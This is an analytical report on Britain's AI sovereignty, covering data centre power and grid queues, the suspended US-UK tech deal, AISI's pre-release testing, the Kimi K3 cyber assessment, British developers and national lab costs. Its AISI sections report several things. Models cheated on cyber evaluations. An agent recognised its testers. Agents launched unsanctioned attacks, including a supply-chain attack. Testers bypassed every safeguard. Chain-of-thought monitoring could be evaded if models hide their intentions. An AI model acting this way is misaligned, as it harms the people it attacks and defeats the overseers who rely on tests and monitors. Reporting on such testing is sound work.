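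High electricity prices affect training more than inference. A company can train a model wherever electricity is cheap and then copy the weights to Britain, but a bank that must keep its data in Britain needs the inference done there. So the private data centres that do get built in Britain will probably run mostly models trained elsewhere.

The wait for a grid connection can be worse than the price, because a data centre earns nothing until it has power. Ingham reported figures from Ofgem, the energy regulator, showing that contracted offers to connect new users rose from 41 gigawatts to 125 between November 2024 and June 2025. Data centres made up at least 80 gigawatts. InternetUA reported that by June 2026, 315 data centres were waiting for a total of 73 gigawatts, while national demand peaks at around 45. About a hundred planned to build their own gas power stations.

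Most of those projects will surely never be built. Developers apply for several sites and keep a place in the queue in case one works out, which delays everybody behind them. In July Ofgem proposed a fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, which developers would get back once their project had power but lose if they left the queue early. For 90 megawatts that is £21 million to £64 million, enough to deter a speculator but not Microsoft. The fee might not have saved the Loughton project, where Nscale already had a connection agreement and blames a grid problem across London.

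The government's main remedy is AI Growth Zones, areas where it promises data centre developers faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. It named Culham in Oxfordshire first, then zones in north-east England, Wales and Scotland. In November 2025 it announced electricity discounts from 2027 for data centres in places where the grid often has more power than it can send south. The largest discount, in Scotland, would be up to 2.4 pence per kilowatt-hour, which is small compared with the gap of 15 pence. The north-east would get up to 1.4 pence.

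The zones make more sense as a way to reach spare electricity than as a way to make it cheap. It is sensible to build in Scotland, where the grid operator sometimes pays wind farms to switch off. Loughton was never in a zone, and being in one doesn't guarantee a customer. Computer Weekly noted that the sites affected by OpenAI's pause are in the north-east zone, around North Tyneside and Blyth.

### The agreement between the governments

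The companies' pledges are separate from the Technology Prosperity Deal, which Britain and the United States signed during the same visit, though people often confuse the two. The deal is a memorandum about cooperation in AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* calls the two governments "Participants", the usual word in documents that aren't treaties. Because the pledges were separate, suspending the memorandum didn't in itself cancel any data centres.

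techUK's *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) records that ministers were to set up a working group within six months. The United States suspended the deal after three. Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025) reported American frustration with Britain's online safety rules, its food standards and its digital services tax, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. British ministers insisted then that they would not negotiate away the tax or the digital rules.

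By August 2026, after the Trump administration threatened tariffs of 100%, Britain had signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax, Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. In late October, Kirkwood (2026) found in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that talks on the technology deal had partly revived but remained stuck on the tax and online safety.

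### The layers of one data centre

Several companies control different parts of a data centre, under different laws. Loughton is a good example because the partners described their plan in some detail. This is roughly how it would have worked if Microsoft had stayed:

| Layer | Who would own or control it | Whose law matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Nscale | British |
| Grid connection | UK Power Networks | British |
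| Chips | Presumably Nscale, perhaps with lenders holding a claim on them | British while they stay in Essex, American if Nscale wants to export them |
| Cloud software | Microsoft | American |
| Customers | Any business or public body renting from Microsoft | The customer's own |
| Models | Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers | American for most closed models |

Nscale has its headquarters in London, but its owners are international. Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reported that Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, was taking a 9.3% stake, and that the other investors included Nvidia, Finland's Nokia and the American firm Point72. Nscale plans to list its shares in New York. British courts can still give the company orders about a building in Essex, regardless of who owns its shares or where they are listed.

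American law would reach the software and models most easily. If the US government issued another order like the one of June 2026, Microsoft would have to stop offering the model named in the order, whether from Loughton or from Virginia. The machines would keep running, and customers could switch to other models.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets American courts demand data that an American provider controls, wherever the provider stores it. In 2025 a Microsoft executive told French senators that he couldn't guarantee French data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. American sanctions can disrupt access to services too. The Associated Press reported that year that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after Washington imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft said it had not cut off the court itself.

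Washington has less control over the chips. As with Isambard-AI, an American order couldn't easily stop chips already running in Britain, though it could cut off repairs and updates. American export rules still apply to many advanced chips after they are sold, so Nscale might need a licence to ship them from Essex to another country.

### Taking over capacity in a crisis

In a serious enough emergency, ministers could probably seize a data centre, because regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 can provide for the requisition or confiscation of property. The loss of an AI model might count as such an emergency if it disrupted hospitals or payments, but not if it only slowed programmers' work.

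The government requisitioned the liners *Canberra* and *QE2* to carry troops in the Falklands War of 1982, which is a partial precedent for taking over a data centre. The ships came with crews who knew how to run them. A government that took over Loughton would get the chips, the cooling equipment and perhaps Nscale's technicians, but Microsoft's staff would still hold the passwords to the cloud software. Officials would have to wipe the machines, install their own software and load an open-weight model.

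The 23,000 chips could hold well over a thousand copies of Kimi K3, compared with about 170 on Isambard-AI. But the work could take weeks if nobody had practised it, and it would disconnect all the existing customers, some of which might be hospitals. The government would probably also have to pay a lot of compensation, and foreign investors would remember the episode for a long time.

Ministers would do better to reserve capacity in advance by contract. The companies' 2025 announcements do not mention any government right to capacity. But capacity can change hands quickly when a deal falls through. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI failed to close a deal for about half of Nscale's 230-megawatt site in Narvik, Norway, and that Microsoft took the space. If a similar deal fell through in Britain, a ministry with money and a draft contract could take the capacity.

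### Whether the pledges deepen dependence

In *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, Fattahi (2025) argues that relying on the largest American cloud companies for computing locks customers in and puts control of their data at risk. A hospital trust that has spent years fitting its records to Microsoft's software can't quickly move to another provider, even a cheaper British one. American data centres also compete with British-owned ones for land, engineers and grid connections.

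Defenders can reply that most of this dependence would exist anyway. If Microsoft hadn't built in Acton, its British customers would probably have rented the same software from Microsoft in Dublin or Amsterdam. They would be just as locked in, and the chips would be outside the jurisdiction of British courts. This is a good argument for foreign-owned centres that use spare power, but a much weaker one for centres that take a grid connection a British-owned project could have used.

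The data centres' employment benefits are modest. Nscale's £2 billion site at Loughton would support 250 permanent jobs, or £8 million per job, although construction would temporarily employ more people. Microsoft's spending on staff and training probably does more for British workers than its data centres. Local councils also collect business rates from the buildings. British engineers learn to run large clusters, a skill that any national laboratory would need.

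The evidence so far suggests that the investments weaken Britain's bargaining position. The American government suspended the technology deal to get concessions on tax and food, and Britain began to make them. Ministers who have advertised £31 billion of investment as an achievement can't easily risk losing it. The investments might still give Britain some leverage, since a company with billions of pounds of equipment in the country has a reason to lobby Washington against cutting Britain off.

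### Terms that would make capacity assured

A government contract could turn some privately owned chips into capacity that Britain could count on. It would need to cover at least these points:

- **Priority:** the operator sets aside a stated number of chips, or clears other customers off them within hours of a government notice.
- **Local control:** staff in Britain hold the passwords and encryption keys, and can run the machines with no connection to the parent company.
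- **Step-in rights:** if the operator fails, goes bankrupt or obeys a foreign order to stop, the government can appoint another operator. Lenders have to agree to this in advance, or they might take the chips first.
- **Models:** the site stores tested copies of open-weight models, and of closed ones if a developer and its government allow it.
- **Spares and power:** the operator keeps replacement parts on site and has a protected electricity supply.
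- **Practice:** the two sides rehearse the switch at least once a year.

The cost would be manageable. If a newer Nvidia chip rents for about £3 an hour, renting 5,000 for a year would cost roughly £130 million. A right to interrupt other customers in an emergency should be cheaper, because the operator could rent the chips to others when the government didn't need them.

In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for computing that can run disconnected from Google's own network. Google offers a version of Gemini for such systems. If the ministry installs it, a British public body would have a working copy of a DeepMind model that nobody in California could switch off remotely, though it might eventually stop working if the software needs Google to renew a licence. Ministers could ask for the same arrangement for civilian services.

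## The AI Security Institute and Britain's weight in negotiations

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable AI models for the British government, often before their release. Few governments have an institute as good, and ministers treat it as their best claim to a say in how the world handles frontier AI. But AISI can't force developers to provide their models, and there is no publicly known case of its findings stopping a release.

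### From a taskforce to the Cabinet Office

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Sunak's government created in 2023 with an initial £100 million and which was led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. By May 2024, according to its own progress reports, AISI had hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, built a technical team of more than 30 and announced an office in San Francisco. In 2025 it had over 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, roughly a fifteenth of what DeepMind's British company spent on staff in 2024.

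Some of those recruits were already in London because DeepMind was based there. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, used to work at DeepMind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with drawing top technical talent into government on lower pay than companies offer. A country without a frontier lab would have found it harder to recruit such people, so AISI is probably one of the more useful things Britain has gained from hosting DeepMind.

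In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child abuse images, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and some observers saw both decisions as a courtesy to the new Trump administration. The research changed less than the new name suggests. AISI still studies how people might lose control of AI. By February 2026 its Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI do what people intend, had £27 million and had chosen 60 projects.

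Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. In September the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, formerly the institute's chief technology officer, had been appointed its vice-chair and would also advise the prime minister's AI Taskforce on security (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute's leaders are now close to the prime minister, which makes it easier to warn him. It also makes the institute look less independent, which might concern foreign governments if they had to rely on its results.

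The October Budget gave AISI £120 million. The Prime Minister's Office has since quoted £500 million for testing frontier AI, but that sum also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

### How a test before release works

A developer usually gives the institute remote access to a nearly finished model some days or weeks before launch, and keeps the weights on its own computers. For some tests the developer also switches off safeguards, because testers can't tell whether a model is able to write an attack if it refuses to try. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given AISI's testers prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse, neither of which ordinary customers get.

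The testers connect the model to software that lets it run commands and use tools inside an isolated network. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as how far it gets in a simulated cyberattack or whether it helps novices plan laboratory work that normally needs an expert. In others, skilled testers try to get round the model's filters and record how long it takes. AISI also looks for models that cheat, sabotage their work or exceed their instructions.

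By December 2025 the institute had tested over 30 models and had shared the results mostly with just the developers and the rest of government, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The developer decides whether to fix a problem, delay the launch or go ahead anyway. AISI can't demand access to a model or its weights, more time for testing, or a delay to the launch. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when the official and company assessments differ.

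Tests can be unreliable even when AISI has access to a model. AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations in July 2026. It also found that models score higher when testers let them use more computing power, so a rushed or cheap test can understate a model's abilities. In another AISI experiment, an AI agent in a sealed environment named the institute and identified one of its operators. A model that detects government testers might behave better than it would for a customer.

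During a routine cyber test at the institute in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. The failure was awkward for AISI because it hopes to check how well others contain their AI agents. It disclosed the incident, investigated it and tightened its security. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing about a similar accident at OpenAI, call containment a discipline that any organisation can practise without owning a frontier model.

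### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed ExploitBench, the test on flaws in Google's browser software. It measures how far a model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack, from making the program crash to running the attacker's code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such tasks. Kimi K3 never reached the last milestone, so its score must come from the earlier ones.

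The simulated company network, called "The Last Ones", had about 20 machines. The model started with a foothold inside it and had 32 steps to complete, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

Kimi K3 completed the whole chain once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is therefore probably better evidence of the gap. The network was also easier to attack than a real one. It had no active defenders, nothing happened when the model set off an alarm, and the designers had deliberately left a route through.

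AISI and CAISI also place models on a single scale of cyber ability:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

A model 400 points ahead has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model has an even chance, the stronger one has about a 91% chance with a 400-point lead and about a 76% chance with a 200-point lead. The testers placed Kimi K3 on the scale using only ExploitBench, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Its position is less certain than the other models' positions as a result.

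Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The testers ran the American models without safeguards, which presumably only their developers could have arranged, whereas anyone can test an open-weight model like Kimi K3. British officials therefore had access to privileged results within weeks of the June shutdown, although the testing may have happened earlier or on the American side.

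### The wider trends

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is still its latest general survey. It draws on two years of tests, and these are its main findings:

- Models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024.
- On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.
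- The testers got round the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a method that worked on a wide range of harmful requests rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.
- Open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind closed ones.

The figures on capability were out of date within months. In 2026 the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks a model could finish alone was doubling faster than before. That July, it compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on the same cyber tasks. It found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A minister would need figures like these to judge how long Britain could safely rely on open-weight models, and few other governments could have produced them.

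### Access by agreement

At Bletchley in 2023, the leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that most had not yet let AISI test models before release, and that Google DeepMind had gone furthest toward allowing it. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch.

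Google's later record is uneven. It told Time magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing the model in March 2025. That release led sixty parliamentarians to accuse Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 that November, and by October 2026 AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon. The institute has published posts about particular models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Chinese developers, but it has not named Gemini in the title of any blog post since 2024. The public therefore knows less about its tests of Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London, than about its tests of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are based in San Francisco. This may be chance, or Google may prefer it that way.

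AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, alongside the government's wider memorandum with Google. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data and ideas, joint publications and teams working together. The first two subjects are AI's effect on the economy and the monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A person or a second AI system can check this text for signs that the model is planning something its users wouldn't want. The method works only while models reason in readable words and don't learn to hide their intentions. DeepMind's staff can study whether these conditions hold more closely than any outsider can.

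The promise of access to unreleased models is in the wider memorandum, which isn't legally binding, and not in the announcement of the research agreement. Joint research may still help in practice, because a company is less likely to forget to consult people it writes papers with. But AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, which gives it a reason to be gentle with them in public. There is no evidence that it has been, and its September 2026 post about unsanctioned attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations was blunt.

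The most worrying lapse for the institute came in September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The White House demanded to see new models before the British did, for reasons unrelated to the quality of AISI's work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that an approach to testing built around early access is under threat, and that the institute should prove its value in other ways too.

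### Whether expertise brings influence

AISI has influenced other testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with similar institutes, including France and Japan, and say that Britain often helped to set them up. It has agreements with several of them, and issued a joint statement with Germany in June 2026. The institutes' international network met in Seoul that July to work on common methods. Any of them can use AISI's testing software, Inspect, for free. This matters because officials who measure a danger in the same way find it easier to agree on a limit.

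The institute has also influenced developers. OpenAI said in 2025 that AISI's testers had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and that it had fixed problems as a result. But OpenAI had its own reasons to fix these faults, so this is weaker evidence of influence than a case in which a company did something expensive because the institute asked.

The best argument for AISI's diplomatic value is that it could help verify an international agreement on AI. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI, each would suspect the other of cheating, and neither would want foreign inspectors to see its weights. Someone would have to work out how to check a claim about a model without learning its secrets. Arms control offers a partial precedent. From 2007, Britain and Norway practised a way for inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons to confirm that another state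 had dismantled a warhead, without learning how the warhead worked. Norway had no nuclear weapons, but its expertise gave it a part in designing the inspection.

AISI has only some of the skills needed to verify an AI agreement. It is good at testing what a finished model can do, so it could help check a promise not to release models above a certain level of cyber ability. Checking a cap on the size of training runs would require counting chips and inspecting data centres, most of which are in the United States and China. Beijing might also doubt the neutrality of an institute that publishes jointly with the American government and sits in a British prime minister's department. Britain could more easily help design the checks than carry them out in China.

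Sceptics say Britain only advises on decisions that others make, and the events of 2026 mostly support them. AISI had tested Fable 5, but Lutnick decided what to do about it. In October the White House reportedly dropped its objection to early British testing, perhaps because American officials value AISI's work, though the reports don't give a reason. Britain's expertise has got it early access from companies, which most countries don't have, but isn't known to have won it any concession from the American government, except possibly the White House's change of position on testing.

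### The Manchester Compact

On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham that, although they were highly uncertain, they thought AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham read part of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, which shows that the institute has influence over at least its own government.

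Burnham answered with a proposal for a "Manchester Compact". It would rest on four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

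AISI is to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Britain then takes over the presidency and will host the next summit in Manchester in November 2027. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) doubts that Burnham's timetable will hold, based on his first four months in office.

American opposition is the more serious obstacle. In September Burnham told the United Nations that Britain could be an "honest broker" for one set of global standards. Hours earlier Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Burnham is still trying to stay on good terms with Washington. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reported that Burnham also used the UN speech to announce a partnership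 with the United States on AI in defence.

The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the compact. Enikos, a Greek news site relaying a Politico story, describes a "coalition of the willing" facing American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and disagreements inside the British government. A coalition without the two main AI producers would cover few frontier developers, chiefly Google DeepMind's London operation.

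Burnham told MPs that independent experts might work inside the labs, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He could try this in Britain without waiting for a treaty if Google let AISI staff work at King's Cross and Washington didn't object. Britain would then have a working example to bring to Manchester. If Google refused, other governments would question why labs in Tennessee or Hangzhou should accept an arrangement that the London lab had rejected.

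Byrne asked Burnham whether the developers would go along with his principles, and said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's work. Burnham replied that people in the labs, including Anthropic, had told him that intervention was needed. They may well have been sincere, but a company can want rules for everyone and still resist showing its own records. Byrne's committee is now taking evidence on a global convention, which sounds firmer than a compact.

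### A legal right to test

To be useful, the statutory right of access that the committee found missing would have to specify how early AISI gets a model, whether it can test models that a company uses only internally, and whether the company must switch off safeguards and show the model's reasoning. It would also need a penalty, because without one a developer in a hurry could release a model before giving AISI the required access.

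Reynolds raised the risk that Britain might lose models altogether. Another risk is that companies might give AISI only the minimum the law required. They now share some things that a statute would be unlikely to list, such as prototypes and candid conversations with their engineers. A British right would in any case be strongest over what is physically in London, namely DeepMind's staff and any documents they keep there.

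The text agreed in Manchester would be better evidence of Britain's influence abroad than passing such a law, which would only show whether developers comply or leave. If the text gives AISI or the international network a defined job, with access that Washington and Beijing have both accepted, expertise will have given Britain a real part in the decision. If the leaders praise the institute's work but let the companies decide on access, the sceptics will have been right.

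## British-owned developers and what a national frontier lab would take

No British-owned company appears to have released a frontier model by early December 2026. Ineffable Intelligence, the best funded of them, is pursuing a different method from the leading labs. Cosine promised a "sovereign frontier" model by the end of the year, but with very little computing power to train it. A national lab able to train a model the size of Grok 4 would cost very roughly £8 billion over five years. One able to train a frontier model of late 2026 would cost about £63 billion and would probably be behind by the time it opened.

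### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver, formerly head of reinforcement learning at DeepMind, runs Ineffable from London. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers, gives the company's value as $5.1 billion including the new money, so investors bought about 22% of the company for $1.1 billion, or roughly £850 million.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, receives a reward when it does well, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. The leading labs also use reinforcement learning, but only after training their models on an enormous amount of human writing. Ineffable wants to build a "superlearner" that learns from its own experience. If that works, a British company could reach the frontier without first matching the American labs at what they already do well.

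The method has had its greatest successes in games, where a computer can play millions of matches and the score shows who won. Nobody can run clinical trials on that scale, so Ineffable will need either very good simulations or subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer. Its valuation mostly reflects Silver's record, because the company doesn't seem to have published any results yet.

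The American firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, as Muvija M reported for Reuters, and Nvidia and Google took part. Quartz (2026) relays a report that Nvidia's venture arm invested at least $250 million, which would be about 5% of the company. The government-owned British Business Bank invested $20 million, or about 0.4%, and the Sovereign AI Fund also invested. The fund's entire £500 million would have bought only about 13% of the company.

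Silver, his staff and the earliest backers presumably own most of the rest. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) cites Companies House records showing that Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur, set up the company in November 2025. By February 2026, Rose was no longer a "person with significant control", which usually means someone holding more than a quarter of the shares or votes. Ineffable is therefore probably British-controlled for now. But large investors often negotiate a veto over major decisions, and each new funding round will shrink Silver's share. If a foreign company tried to buy Ineffable, ministers could at least review the deal under the 2021 takeover law.

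Ineffable will rent Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips from Google Cloud, according to Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. Google is thus its investor, its supplier and, through DeepMind, its competitor. The deal may still give Ineffable more computing than the British state could. If it spent half its money on chips that each do the work of two and a half H100s and rent for £3 an hour, then at 40% utilisation it could perform:

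(£423 million ÷ £3) × 3,600 seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about what xAI used to train Grok 4, and seven times what the whole of Isambard-AI could do in a year. (Reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently, so the real figure might be well below this.)

### Cosine and Lumen Sovereign

Cosine is much smaller. Alistair Pullen and Yang Li founded it in 2022, and Startups Magazine reports that it has raised $8 million. It went through Y Combinator, an American start-up programme that normally takes about 7% of a company, so the founders may well still hold a majority. It sells coding tools to customers, such as defence contractors, that want to run AI on their own machines with no outside connection.

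Cosine's planned model, Lumen Sovereign, is meant to write software and do specialised work such as checking money-laundering alerts and coordinating clinical trials. In July, Cosine (2026) repeated that it aimed to finish the model by the end of the year. The company doesn't appear to have released it by early December, so there are no scores to report.

Accounts of how Cosine is building Lumen Sovereign conflict. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) says that Cosine is not adapting an existing open-source checkpoint (a saved set of weights), and FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK's first sovereign frontier AI model* says "built from scratch". But Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) describes taking a "known-good" mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few of the model's many parts work on any given word, and "upcycling"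 it to a larger size. Upcycling usually means copying the trained parts of an existing model to make a bigger one, then training that further.

Other phrases in Cosine's plan suggest the same thing. It mentions "continual pre-training", which ordinarily starts from existing weights, and "instruction recovery", which would make little sense if the model had never followed instructions before. Cosine probably did not have a large model of its own to enlarge, because Pullen told NVIDIA that the company had never had this level of compute before. Most likely, Cosine is training somebody else's open-weight model on new data that Cosine supplies. Cosine could settle the question by naming the starting model.

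Cosine's computing budget also makes it very unlikely that the company will produce a frontier model. It plans to use 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, or under four days of the whole machine. At 40% utilisation that is about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, one seven-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours for its V3 model in 2024, and people admired how little that was. Cosine could make a useful coding model with a fifth as much, especially if it starts from the weights of a good existing model.

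The large companies backing Lumen Sovereign have signed only memoranda of understanding to help shape it, which Constantin makes clear are not orders. If Cosine delivers it, the number of these companies that become paying customers will be better evidence of demand than the signing ceremony.

### Other companies

Several British developers have chosen narrower problems, which seems sensible given their budgets. Prima Mente is training models on biological data to find subtypes of Alzheimer's disease. Cursive is working on systems that keep learning from new data over long periods. Doubleword, which researchers from University College London and Oxford founded in 2021, makes other people's models cheaper to run.

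Flower Labs, a Cambridge spinout, has made the boldest claim about a general model, describing its own as "competitive" with those of OpenAI and Anthropic (Tech.eu, *Cambridge University spinout launches AI model "competitive" with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The word "competitive" calls for caution, since plenty of models are competitive with the leaders on some test. Felicis, an American firm, led Flower's main funding round in 2024.

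Former DeepMind staff keep starting new companies. *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Thore Graepel, one of the creators of AlphaGo, had started a London lab. One of the lab's co-founders says the arguments today's models produce "basically can't be trusted". Researchers who worked on Genie, DeepMind's system for generating interactive worlds, have founded Emulate, which was in talks to raise up to $700 million, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026).

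### How the state supports them

The Sovereign AI Fund buys shares in companies alongside private investors. Sovereign AI, the unit that runs it, also offers start-ups time on public supercomputers and help with visas. For a company like Cosine, the computing time matters more than the investment. "Access to Isambard enables the project, full stop," Pullen told NVIDIA. For Ineffable, which has a Google contract and £850 million, the state's contribution is probably more useful as a sign of government backing than for the money or computing it provides.

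Sovereign AI also runs a separate £180 million procurement scheme, in which the government acts as an early customer. A public body describes a problem, a company develops a solution and tests it in real use, and the company keeps the intellectual property. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced its first two contracts on 2 December:

- **Arondite**, a defence company, gets £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the systems underneath.
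- **Doubleword** gets £2 million over 18 months to give government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of output.

Neither Doubleword nor Arondite is building a frontier model. Their work should make it easier to switch models when a foreign one becomes unavailable, which would have been valuable in June 2026. Together, their contracts use less than 3% of the £180m Sovereign AI scheme's money. A second round opens on 7 December, according to *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026).

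The government has made a £150 million advance market commitment to chip designers, promising to buy inference chips only if they meet a set standard. Donors used the same idea from 2009 to get drug companies to supply pneumonia vaccines to poor countries. A chip start-up can show investors the promise as evidence of a first customer, but it still has to raise the money to design the chip. The University of Bristol named Fractile and OLIX as British firms that might benefit, and said the award was due in the summer.

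Inference is a reasonable place for a newcomer to compete with Nvidia. To produce each token (a short word or part of one), a model has to read its active weights from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so if a model needs 50 gigabytes of weights per token, one chip serving one user can't exceed about 67 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic is. Fractile is trying to do the arithmetic where the weights are stored. If it succeeds, Britain would own technology that American AI companies might want to buy, which is closer to leverage than anything else in the programme. Even then, a factory in Taiwan would probably still make the chips.

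The University of Bristol also lists a fund for new hardware companies, with up to £150 million from the British Business Bank. Playground Global, a venture firm from California, manages it, so British ownership evidently isn't a strict condition of British support. The number of American-owned companies in the main fund also suggests this.

### What a national lab would cost

Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who heads AI research at Thomson Reuters, says a model trained from scratch would cost a billion dollars and even then "might just" be competitive (Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*). That is a plausible price for one model, but a lab has to keep making new ones.

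A hypothetical lab with a machine equivalent to 120,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training in four months. A larger lab, with the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, could in the same time complete a training run of the size the trend projects for late 2026. Each lab would take one year to build and would then operate for four. It would do one main training run a year, taking a third of the machine's time, and use the rest for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

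| Cost over five years | Smaller lab | Larger lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | £1.8bn | £18bn |
| Buildings, cooling and grid connection | £1bn | £10bn |
| Replacing the chips once | £1.8bn | £18bn |
| Electricity for four years | £0.9bn | £9bn |
| Staff for five years | £2bn | £6bn |
| Data, security and everything else | £0.5bn | £2bn |
| **Total** | **£8bn** | **£63bn** |

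Most of these figures rest on rough assumptions. Computing equipment costs £15,000 per H100-equivalent, less than Isambard-AI's £25,000 because newer chips provide more computing power per pound. Each H100-equivalent draws about 0.8 kilowatts including cooling, so the labs need about 100 and 1,000 megawatts respectively. Buildings cost £10 million per megawatt.

The electricity price comes from a better source, the Social Market Foundation, a think tank cited by Computer Weekly. It found that powering a 100-megawatt data centre costs about £226.5 million a year in Britain, compared with £156.3 million in France and £67 million in Sweden. Putting the larger lab in Sweden would save over £6 billion in four years, but the British government would then need a treaty to guarantee its access to the lab's computers.

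Pay is the hardest item to estimate. The table is based on 500 people in the smaller lab and 1,500 in the larger, at an average of £800,000 each a year, including shares and employer's taxes. This is well above DeepMind's average of about £450,000 around 2020 because pay has risen since. Civil service salaries would reduce the total but make the lab much worse. Doubling everyone's pay would add only about a tenth to the cost of the larger lab, so it would be a mistake to spend less on staff to protect the budget for chips.

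The smaller lab is affordable at £1.6 billion a year, about 2% of the government's planned spending on the armed forces, which totals £298 billion over four years. The larger lab would cost about 17% of that spending. Revenue from customers might cover some of the cost, but a new lab couldn't count on it.

The existing £500 million fund is much smaller than the cost of a national frontier lab. It would pay the smaller lab's staff for 15 months, or rent enough chips for one training run the size of Grok 4's with about £80 million left over.

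#### The £20 billion appeal

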